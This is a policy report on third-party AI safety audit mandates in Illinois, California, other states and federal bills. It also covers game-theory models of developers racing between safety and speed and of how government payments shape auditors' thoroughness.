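# When paying for or requiring third-party AI safety audits leads to overregulation

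## What third-party AI audits are and how governments promote them

A third-party AI audit is a check of a developer's AI systems or safety practices by an organisation independent of that developer. Outside accountants have long audited company books in a similar way. Lawmakers have recently turned to audits for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because they fear these models might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without supervision or escape their developer's control. A government can order audits, license the people who do them, give legal advantages to developers who volunteer, or pay the auditors. Each of these measures may reduce risk, but its burdens may also outweigh the harm it prevents.

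Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026 as SB 315, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. If the first audit uncovers a neglected safeguard, and repairing it stops an attack that would have killed thousands, the audit is clearly worth its fee. But if the developer's models were never going to cause harm on that scale, the developer pays for months of auditing, engineers drop their own projects to answer questions, and a useful model may come out later, all without averting any harm. In that case the law leaves society worse off. Legislators cannot know in advance which case they face, so they have to weigh how likely and how large the harm is, how much of it an audit would prevent, and how much money and time the audit would take.

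### What auditors examine and who pays them

AI audits vary widely in depth. Some review only documents and procedures, such as the developer's published safety rules, records of its release decisions, its incident logs, and the powers of the staff in charge. This is enough to find out whether a company does what it has promised. Other audits test a model's behaviour. The auditor sends it requests and records the results, for instance whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen after someone has worked hard to get round its refusals. The deepest audits need internal access, including unreleased models, training records, interviews with staff, and sometimes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output).

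Testing an AI system is harder than checking a company's paperwork. Evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remain notoriously hard to build, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and colleagues write in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. They add that there is little agreement among experts about which risks matter most, and that it is hard to foresee how customers will use or misuse a system. AI auditors have no settled standard for judging a model like the one accountants have for judging a balance sheet.

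The developer usually pays for the audit. Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, provided that neither has a financial interest in the other and that no part of the payment depends on the result. California's new rules for auditors, described below, allow payment "at reasonable market rates" on the same condition. These clauses stop a developer from directly buying a favorable report, but they do less about the incentive an auditor may have to please the developer in the hope of being hired again.

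### Mandates, payments, licences and legal protection

An audit mandate is a law that requires a developer to be audited. It creates demand from developers that would otherwise have bought no audit, or a cheaper one. Its strength depends on the penalty for refusing and on what the auditor must examine.

An auditor incentive is a government payment to auditors, flat or conditional, meant to make thorough auditing worth their while. A careful audit costs the auditor more than a careless one, and a client who wants a favourable result has little reason to pay the difference, so the government might pay it instead. Game theorists have modelled how such payments change the conduct of auditors and developers. The Illinois ban on result-based pay binds only the developer, so it would not stop the state from rewarding an auditor who catches a violation, but the Act provides no such reward.

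Licensing determines who may audit. It can raise quality by keeping out incompetent or compromised auditors, but it can also reduce supply, because each condition will exclude some capable firms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, expects few candidates to qualify under the Illinois rules in the short term, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence.

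Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed a licensing system called regulatory markets. The government sets a target, such as a maximum tolerable rate of some kind of accident, then licenses private regulators and requires each AI company to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the target. The government supervises them and withdraws the licence of any whose clients fall short. People with technical skill thus design the checks, while elected officials still decide how much risk is acceptable. The weak point is the competition, because a developer may prefer the regulator that demands least, and the government has to notice when a regulator is too lax. It could do so by counting if the harm were as common as car accidents, but when catastrophes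 might come once in decades, or never, a good regulator and a lax one can have the same clean record for years.

Several American bills include a similar idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body that checks AI developers. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer for the organisation Fathom says Fathom began working on the IVO model a decade ago, and supports the model by arguing that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

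Governments can also promote audits by offering legal protection to certified developers, which requires neither compulsion nor public money. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against certain lawsuits over harm, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". By May of that year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the shield had become a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured party proved otherwise. For a company facing large claims, that could be worth far more than an auditor's fee. But injured people would find it harder to recover their losses, and if the certificate is easy to get, developers also have less reason to be careful. Legislators dropped the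 presumption before the bill passed.

### When a requirement becomes overregulation

Overregulation here means regulation whose costs to society, including delayed benefits, exceed the value of the harm it prevents. Much of the harm at issue is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than the developer who causes it, so a rule can be worthwhile for society even if developers dislike it or lose a good deal of money by it.

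Invented figures can show when an audit is worth its cost. Suppose an audit costs $3 million a year in fees and staff time and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. If that chance was 1%, the audit saves an average of $5 million a year and is worth having. If it was 0.1%, an equally good audit saves only $500,000 a year, a net loss to society of $2.5 million. If the audit also delays a product worth $1 million a day to its users by ten days, the total cost rises to $13 million, and the audit is worth it only if the yearly chance of an accident exceeds 2.6%. A larger possible accident raises the savings in proportion. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, halving a 0.1% chance saves $50 million a year, well above the $13 million cost.

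Audits burden developers with more than fees. Engineers and lawyers have to assemble records and sit through interviews. Each outsider with access to unreleased models or security plans also increases the risk of a leak. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and insist on review at their own premises, which lowers that risk but makes the auditor's work slower and shallower. Audits can also delay a release if it has to wait for the auditor or for staff busy with the audit. A fixed cost that a large company hardly notices may keep a small rival out of the market, and the weaker competition then hurts customers. The law firm Cooley adds that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, a serious concern for companies. Whether this also harms society depends on whether the lawsuits are deserved. Similarly, when a customer moves to a competitor,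 the lost sale is a loss to the developer but not wholly a loss to the public.

Overregulation, as this report uses the term, can happen even when an audit works perfectly. The auditor catches the developer cutting corners, and the developer slows down and takes more care, but the extra care is not worth the delay. An audit that cannot detect problems is a different failure. It also wastes money and, strictly speaking, ends in a net loss, but the remedy is a better audit. Such audits are a real risk at present. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

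### Illinois: the first American mandate

Most measures that governments have adopted or proposed are mandates and licences, not subsidies. Under the state laws, developers or auditors tend to pay the state. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, and California will charge auditors a registration fee.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first US law to require audits of frontier AI developers, on 6 July 2026. It passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the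 preceding calendar year. These companies must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The audit covers compliance with only one section of the Act, the section on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). A framework is a company's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company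 that promised little and kept its promises could pass.

The Act lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under it. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text.

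Illinois does not require developers to wait for an audit before releasing a model. Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the report may say that none did. The audit is yearly and is not tied to releases. The only condition similar to a pre-release approval is administrative. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. Whatever the audits cost, they should therefore cause almost no direct delay to releases, which removes what may be the largest item in the sum above.

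Penalties are light for companies of this size. A company that skips the audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum first penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit requirement. A developer that cared only about fines might pay the penalty rather than submit to an expensive audit, though few would want the publicity.

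### Other states and other countries

Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York, neither of which requires an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' comparison, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) instead require large developers to disclose their policies on using third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

California has since begun to organise the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced on a bill-tracking site in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs, covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from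 competing AI companies. The law expressly does not require any developer to engage an IVO, and its author's announcement, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. All that remains of the old liability shield is a sentence making the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard relevant, but not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm from AI.

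The second bill, AB 1405, is stricter, but its restrictions apply to auditors, and developers remain free not to buy an audit. The same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines covered audits as those that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate employment with a client during the audit, and the agency can remove them from the registry for violations.

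Virginia has only ordered a study. As introduced, HB 797 would have had a state agency license IVOs, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). The version that became law in April, printed in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, and the scheme's fiscal impact. These are sensible questions to ask before creating a licence, though the effect on a state budget is only a small part of what an audit regime costs.

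The European Union's AI Act will require providers of certain high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for establishing that a product meets legal requirements. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. An outside body takes part only in some cases; in many others, the provider may do the assessment itself. Vietnam's law is more demanding. According to Cooley, it requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. A rule of this kind necessarily causes delay, which Illinois avoids.

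### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, but few have become law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed IVO, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the closest parallel to the draft's IVO provisions. In July, the two lawmakers put part of the draft into a new bill, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte sponsored and Trahan cosponsored. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the bill is called, would create two levels of duty, with the heavier duties added to the lighter ones.

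| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the preceding 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who checks | An independent auditor | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department, as well as the auditor |
| Subject of the check | Whether the developer follows its own published framework | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate |
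| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The lower level resembles the Illinois audit but covers more companies, including those that have spent billions and sold little. The upper level has no counterpart in state law. An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to a statutory cost-benefit test for models, but no provision requires an assessment of whether the IVO's own work prevents more harm than it costs. The yearly government report on the IVO market that the bill requires would cover the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

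A release would also not have to wait for an IVO's approval. The IVO recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model by emergency order. Violations of the assessment duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per day, a much heavier penalty than in Illinois.

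The bill also limits the IVOs' liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This should draw more firms into auditing, because few would accept liability for a disaster in return for an audit fee. It also removes much of the fear of being sued that might otherwise keep auditors careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main incentive. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed the risk test, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

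The FRONTIER Act would also forbid states to adopt or enforce new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, which appears to include the Illinois mandate. It had not become law by late October 2026, when *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the state bills, still treated compliance with federal law as a future matter. The Illinois Act already allows developers to comply by meeting a designated federal standard instead, provided that the standard includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

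Other proposals would have models checked before release. A federal bill from September 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would forbid developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part in a government testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million per day. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting by either a government body or an IVO. Rules like these can stop an unsafe model before it reaches anyone, but safe models also have to wait for the check.

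## A model of when skipping safety work benefits society

A rule that makes developers more careful usually makes them slower too, so its value depends on how much speed they give up and how much danger they avoid. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this trade-off as a game between rival AI developers. They found that, in a short race for a large prize, forcing developers to work safely helps only within a certain range of risk. Above that range developers take care without being told to, and below it they would all earn more by hurrying. The model is far simpler than any real industry, and the subtitle of the 2020 journal version includes the words "idealised AI race". Han and colleagues used a model because too little data existed on the actual race.

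### The rules of the race

Two developers compete to be the first to dominate some field through AI. This takes W rounds at a safe pace. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, and if they finish together they split it. In each round, the developers also share a smaller income b from products sold along the way, in proportion to their speed.

In every round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves at speed 1, while unsafe work avoids that cost and moves at speed s, the speed advantage. If s is 1.5, a developer that always skips safety measures needs about 67 rounds to finish a race that takes a safe developer 100.

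But a developer that works unsafely in every round has a probability p_r, called the disaster risk, of losing everything it has gained in the race. If it works unsafely in only half of the rounds, it runs half that risk. The model also includes a simple form of monitoring, in which somebody may discover the unsafe work in any round and the developer then earns no income for that round.

A developer can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, meaning it starts safely and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that play against each other in pairs. The developers tend to copy whoever earns more instead of calculating which strategy is best, with some errors and occasional random experiments. The result is the share of time that each strategy prevails in the long run. This method, evolutionary game theory, began in the 1970s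 as a way to explain contests between animals.

### When society prefers safety

In a short race with a large prize, almost all of the payoff comes from winning. Han and colleagues' main example has a prize of 10,000 and lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with an ordinary income of 4 and a safety cost of 1. It is therefore reasonable to consider only the prize.

Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers also split it, but after only W/s rounds, so each earns s times as much per round, provided that it escapes disaster. Its average gain is (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). The safe pair does better when

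B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W).

Dividing both sides by B/(2W) leaves 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which is the same as

**p_r > 1 − 1/s.**

"Society" in this model consists of the developers, so it prefers safety whenever the disaster risk is above this threshold. If skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the threshold is 0.33. If it makes them four times as fast, the threshold is 0.75, and skipping safety benefits them on average at any lower risk.

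### When developers choose safety

A developer choosing for itself must also consider what its rival will do. The table shows the developer's average gain per round as a multiple of B/W, the prize per round at the safe pace.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

A safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race and gets nothing. Suppose that s is 1.5 and the disaster risk is 0.7. If its rival is safe, a developer earns 0.5 by being safe and 0.45 by being unsafe. If its rival is unsafe, it earns nothing by being safe and 0.225 by being unsafe. A developer therefore does better by matching its rival, so safe and unsafe behaviour can each sustain itself, and the table alone does not determine which one a population will settle into.

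Game theorists use risk dominance to decide such cases. One strategy risk-dominates another if it earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to play either. In a large population of imitators, the risk-dominant strategy is also more likely to spread from a single newcomer to everyone else. In the example, safety averages 0.25 and haste about 0.34, so haste is risk-dominant, although both developers would be better off if both were safe.

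In general, safety is risk-dominant when the sum of the first row exceeds the sum of the second:

1/2 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2 = (1 − p_r) × 3s/2.

This gives

**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).**

The 3 appears because skipping safety work has an extra benefit for the individual developer. Besides speeding up the work, it lets the developer take the whole prize from a careful rival. Society does not gain from this second benefit, because the rival loses what the developer wins.

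The conditionally safe strategy does not change this threshold. A conditionally safe developer responds to an unsafe rival by skipping safety work too from the second round on, but by then the rival is a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival still wins the prize.

### Three zones

The two thresholds divide all combinations of speed and risk into three zones. In the innovation zone, where p_r is below 1 − 1/s, society prefers haste and developers choose it. In the dilemma zone, between the thresholds, society prefers safety but developers choose haste. In the compliance zone, where p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), society prefers safety and developers choose it.

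At s = 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 0.33 to 0.78. At a risk of 0.6, two unsafe developers keep 0.4 of a gain that is 1.5 times as large, so they earn 0.6 times as much as two safe ones. A rule that forces both to be safe raises their total gains by two thirds. At s = 4, the dilemma zone is much narrower, from 0.75 to 0.92. At a risk of 0.5, which is below this zone, two unsafe developers earn 0.5 × 4 = 2 times as much as two safe ones. The same rule halves their gains, so it is overregulation even though the chance of disaster is 50%.

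In the compliance zone, a safety rule changes little because developers are already careful, though Han and colleagues suggest that encouragement may still help while developers are unsure what to do. The danger of a general rule is that it also applies in the innovation zone, where haste can benefit society. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises later work in which punishing all unsafe behaviour reduced it in the dilemma zone but also suppressed beneficial haste in the innovation zone. Punishing only developers who had voluntarily committed to safety avoided this side effect.

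*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), which extends this model to auditors, reverses the inequality sign in both conditions. It defines p as the chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − p_r, and states that society prefers safety when p > 1/s and that safety is risk-dominant when p > 1/(3s). Both signs should be "<". As printed, the conditions imply that society would prefer safety work when disaster is unlikely and prefer skipping it when disaster is almost certain. The preprint by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) has the same error. It seems to be only a slip, because in both versions Bova and colleagues correctly warn of overregulation where risk is low and the speed advantage is high.

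### More than two developers

Adding competitors widens the range of p_r in which developers skip safety work that would benefit society. With N developers, society's threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but developers choose safety only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. N × H_N is 3 for two developers, as before, and about 11.4 for five.

| Speed advantage s | Society prefers safety above | Two developers choose safety above | Five developers choose safety above |
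|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With more developers, it is more likely that at least one skips safety work and wins the prize, so each has less to gain from being careful. With five developers, the compliance zone almost disappears, and a government could rarely rely on developers to restrain themselves. But the innovation zone is as large as before, and restraining developers there would still do harm.

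Regulation can also be needed when the speed advantage is small. At s = 1.1, skipping safety work saves about a tenth of the time, and society prefers safety at any risk above 9%. Developers would still skip safety work at a risk of 50%, because a slight lead is enough to win everything.

### Long races

If the race takes a million rounds and the prize is still 10,000, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, so developers care mainly about their ordinary income. Speed then no longer affects which choice is better for society, because two equally fast developers split the same income at any speed. Skipping safety work saves only the cost of that work. Monitoring also becomes much more important.

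Developers can even be too careful in a long race. Suppose the income is still 4 per round, safety still costs 1, the speed advantage is still 1.5, and monitors catch an unsafe developer in half of the rounds. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones earn 1.5 each before the risk of disaster, so they do better than two safe ones if that risk is below a third. But developers in the model choose safety at any level of risk, because a safe developer collects the round's whole income whenever monitors catch its rival. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise welfare in such cases.

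They also find too much caution in some long races without any monitoring, but that result is less convincing because it depends on how the model treats the conditionally safe strategy. In this example, that strategy prevails above a risk of 0.25, while safety is better for society only above 0.5. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival works unsafely in nearly every round, yet the preprint's payoff table assigns it no risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the strategy would prevail only above 0.5 and the excess caution would disappear.

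Frontier developers compete for a large future prize but already sell products to many customers, so neither the short nor the long race describes them exactly. The short race is the usual starting point for arguments about AI safety rules, and Bova et al. build on it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's most important limitation is its definition of "society". Bova et al. explicitly define society's preferred outcome as the one that gives the AI companies the greatest total gains. This leaves out users who would benefit from getting a product sooner and anyone an accident might hurt. The worst outcome in the model is that the developers earn nothing, so an accident that ruins its developer counts the same as one that also kills thousands of strangers. Counting harm to outsiders could mean that society should prefer safety in much of the innovation zone.

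Han and colleagues tested a version in which one developer's disaster also destroys some or all of its safe rival's earnings. In the short race, the thresholds stayed the same. This is only slightly reassuring, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost no earnings left to lose. The test also leaves out people outside the race, who may have a great deal to lose.

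The way the model counts time matters nearly as much. It measures gains per round, so a prize that arrives in a quarter of the time counts four times as much. That is reasonable if developers can begin another equally valuable race as soon as they finish the first, but it poorly describes an invention that society needs only once. Suppose careful work would deliver such an invention in eight years and hasty work in two, and people value a benefit 5% less for each year they wait. Having the invention six years earlier then makes it worth about a third more, not four times as much. Society should therefore prefer safety at any risk above about 25%, rather than the 75% threshold that results from counting gains per round.

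The model also assumes that a careful developer does not get the prize when its hasty rival has a disaster, which makes the dilemma zone larger than it might otherwise be. In a real market, the survivor might take over the ruined company's customers. If so, and if the disasters of two unsafe developers were independent, then at s = 1.5 society would prefer safety above a risk of about 0.58 and developers would choose it above about 0.59. The dilemma would almost disappear, because a careful developer would get the prize whenever its hasty rival failed. The original assumption is more realistic if one company's disaster would destroy the market for everybody, for example by turning the public against the technology.

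Han and colleagues also let speed and risk vary independently, so a developer in their model can be four times as fast with hardly any danger. In practice, a developer that skips more checks probably gains more speed and runs more risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) links speed and risk. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. As the gap widens, the danger stays the same or rises.

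Their results also fall into three regions, which describe what firms would do rather than what would be best for society. The firms race when the danger is low, and the leader holds back without government intervention when it is high. In between, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This suggests that a government would sometimes need only to help firms trust each other's restraint, which is less demanding than enforcing safety throughout the race. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster, and note that firms that also considered losses to society would hold back more readily.

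Both models describe developers competing for the lead, but real developers may have other reasons to be careful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting users and institutions. For instance, customers may avoid a supplier they consider unsafe, and companies may cooperate on shared safety tests. Such influences would make safety more attractive than the payoff table implies.

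### People in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a two-person version of the race for small sums of money, and 340 completed the task. Unsafe moves advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The winner received a prize worth £2 but could lose everything earned in the race, with a probability that depended on how often the player had moved unsafely. The maximum risk was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group, which put one group in each zone of the original model.

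According to that model, players should be mostly unsafe at a risk of 0.6 and mostly safe at 0.9. The researchers had preregistered a milder prediction, that players would play safe more often at the higher risk, but they found no difference between the two groups. Players were somewhat more reckless at a risk of 0.1, which the researchers added after seeing how the first participants behaved. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

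A further analysis, not planned in advance, found that players tended to move unsafely after their opponent did. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. If companies behave the same way, a developer that sees a rival skipping safety work may do the same even when the danger to itself is very high, so the compliance zone is less safe than it looks. But the experiment is weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and billions at stake, because its players were strangers playing for a couple of pounds over about ten rounds. Some of its payoffs also differ from the model's, so the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 apply to it only roughly.

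### Regulating without knowing the risk

A government would have to know s and p_r to use the model, and it is likely to know neither. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects, and by the time they are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is difficult. Bova et al. expect governments to know little about the risks of new AI capabilities until those capabilities are entrenched, when it will probably be very hard to influence who controls the market. Governments therefore have to design their audit policies before they know which zone they are in.

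A government can decide whether to require safety without knowing the exact risk of disaster. Suppose that s is 1.5 and the government considers risks of 0.1 and 0.6 equally likely. Unsafe developers would earn 1.35 times as much as safe ones at the lower risk and 0.6 times as much at the higher risk. The average is 0.975, so requiring safety is slightly better. Because gains fall linearly as risk rises, the government only needs to compare its average estimate of the risk, 0.35, with the threshold of 0.33.

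Uncertainty about speed favours haste in this model. If the risk is 0.5 and s is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4, unsafe developers can expect to earn either 0.75 or 2 times as much as safe ones. The average is 1.375, so a safety requirement would give up more than a quarter of the expected gains, even though it would be the right choice if s were 1.5. This happens because higher speed can multiply the gains without limit, while a disaster can at worst reduce them to zero. A government that also counted harm to outsiders could reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimates of speed and risk.

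Bova et al. point out that experts disagree about whether safety can be separated from capability, so even the meaning of s, the speed advantage from skipping safety work, is disputed. If a developer has to make a system reliable before anyone will use it, much safety work is part of building the product, and skipping it saves little time. In that case s would be close to 1, and society would prefer safety at almost any level of risk.

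## How payments to auditors change what auditors and developers do

The race model represents monitoring as a fixed chance of discovery and does not include the people who do it. Bova and colleagues add private auditors as a second population, and these auditors choose how thorough to be. They then compare ways for a government to pay auditors when it cannot tell thorough ones from careless ones. Paying for each violation an auditor catches fails in the model, because good auditors deter violations and so have fewer to be paid for. Paying every auditor, and taking the money back from those who missed a violation, works much better, as long as the government can find out what they missed.

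### Who chooses first and who can see what

In the model, the government requires every developer to have an auditor. The auditor moves first by choosing its quality. A high-quality auditor spends money on skilled staff and tools for testing the most advanced systems. It catches an unsafe developer with probability p_h, the detection rate, which is 0.6 in the main examples. A low-quality auditor saves that money and catches nobody.

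Developers see the quality an auditor has chosen before they make their own choice. They can be always safe, always unsafe or selectively safe, which means working safely only under a high-quality auditor. The selectively safe strategy replaces the one in the original race that copied the rival's last move. Unlike the developers, the government cannot see an auditor's quality and learns about it only from what happens later.

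A high-quality auditor's costs are 1 higher than a low-quality auditor's. With only the fees that developers pay, a low-quality auditor breaks even and a high-quality auditor loses 1 unless the government pays the difference. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this gap might not exist. If customers trusted only products approved by a demanding auditor, developers might pay extra for quality, so the government would not have to.

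### What developers earn

When an auditor catches an unsafe developer, the developer has to slow down to a fraction φ of the safe speed. It can still win, but in the main examples φ is one half, so a safe rival is twice as fast. The table shows a developer's average gain per round under a high-quality auditor, as a multiple of B/W, the prize per round at the safe pace. Under a low-quality auditor, p_h is zero and the table becomes the one for the original race. Safe developers also pay for their safety work, but only 0.01 in these units.

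| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | p_h / (1 + φ) |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p_r)(1 − p_h)s + p_h φ / (1 + φ) | (1 − p_r)(1 − p_h²)s/2 + p_h² φ / (2(1 + φ)) |

A safe developer can now beat an unsafe rival, but only if the auditor catches the rival, and then the safe developer wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), or two thirds. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, s times sooner, if it escapes both the auditor and disaster. If the auditor catches it, it still wins with probability one third and no longer risks a disaster. When both developers are unsafe, at least one escapes the auditor with probability 1 − p_h², and one that escapes still gains from its speed. The final term is their expected payoff if the auditor catches both. In a footnote, Bova and colleagues give such a pair nothing, which would remove that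 term, but the term is small.

The printed table omits the factor s from the cell for an unsafe developer with a safe rival, both in the journal article and in the 2023 preprint by Bova and colleagues. This must be a slip, because the original table by Han and colleagues includes the factor. Without it, the risk above which developers choose safety with no auditor would be 1 − 1/(s + 2), not the 1 − 1/(3s) that both papers use.

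In the main example, the disaster risk is 0.6 and the speed advantage is 1.5, which is in the dilemma zone. The formulas then give these gains:

| | Low-quality auditor, safe rival | Low-quality auditor, unsafe rival | High-quality auditor, safe rival | High-quality auditor, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

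A developer does better by being unsafe under a low-quality auditor and safe under a high-quality one, whatever its rival does. A detection rate of 60% is enough to reverse the developers' choice, so whether they choose to be safe depends on whether auditors choose to be high-quality.

### What auditors earn

The next table gives the auditor's profit for each developer it audits. The figures use a payment g of 1.2.

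| Developers are | Adversarial, high quality | Adversarial, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | g − 1 = 0.2 | g = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | g p_h − 1 = −0.28 | 0 | g p_h² − 1 = −0.57 | 0 |
| Selectively safe | −1 | 0 | g − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

An adversarial incentive pays an auditor only for catching unsafe behaviour. The auditor therefore earns nothing from always-safe developers, and earns g with probability p_h from always-unsafe ones. It also earns nothing from selectively safe developers, because they behave unsafely only under a low-quality auditor, which cannot catch them.

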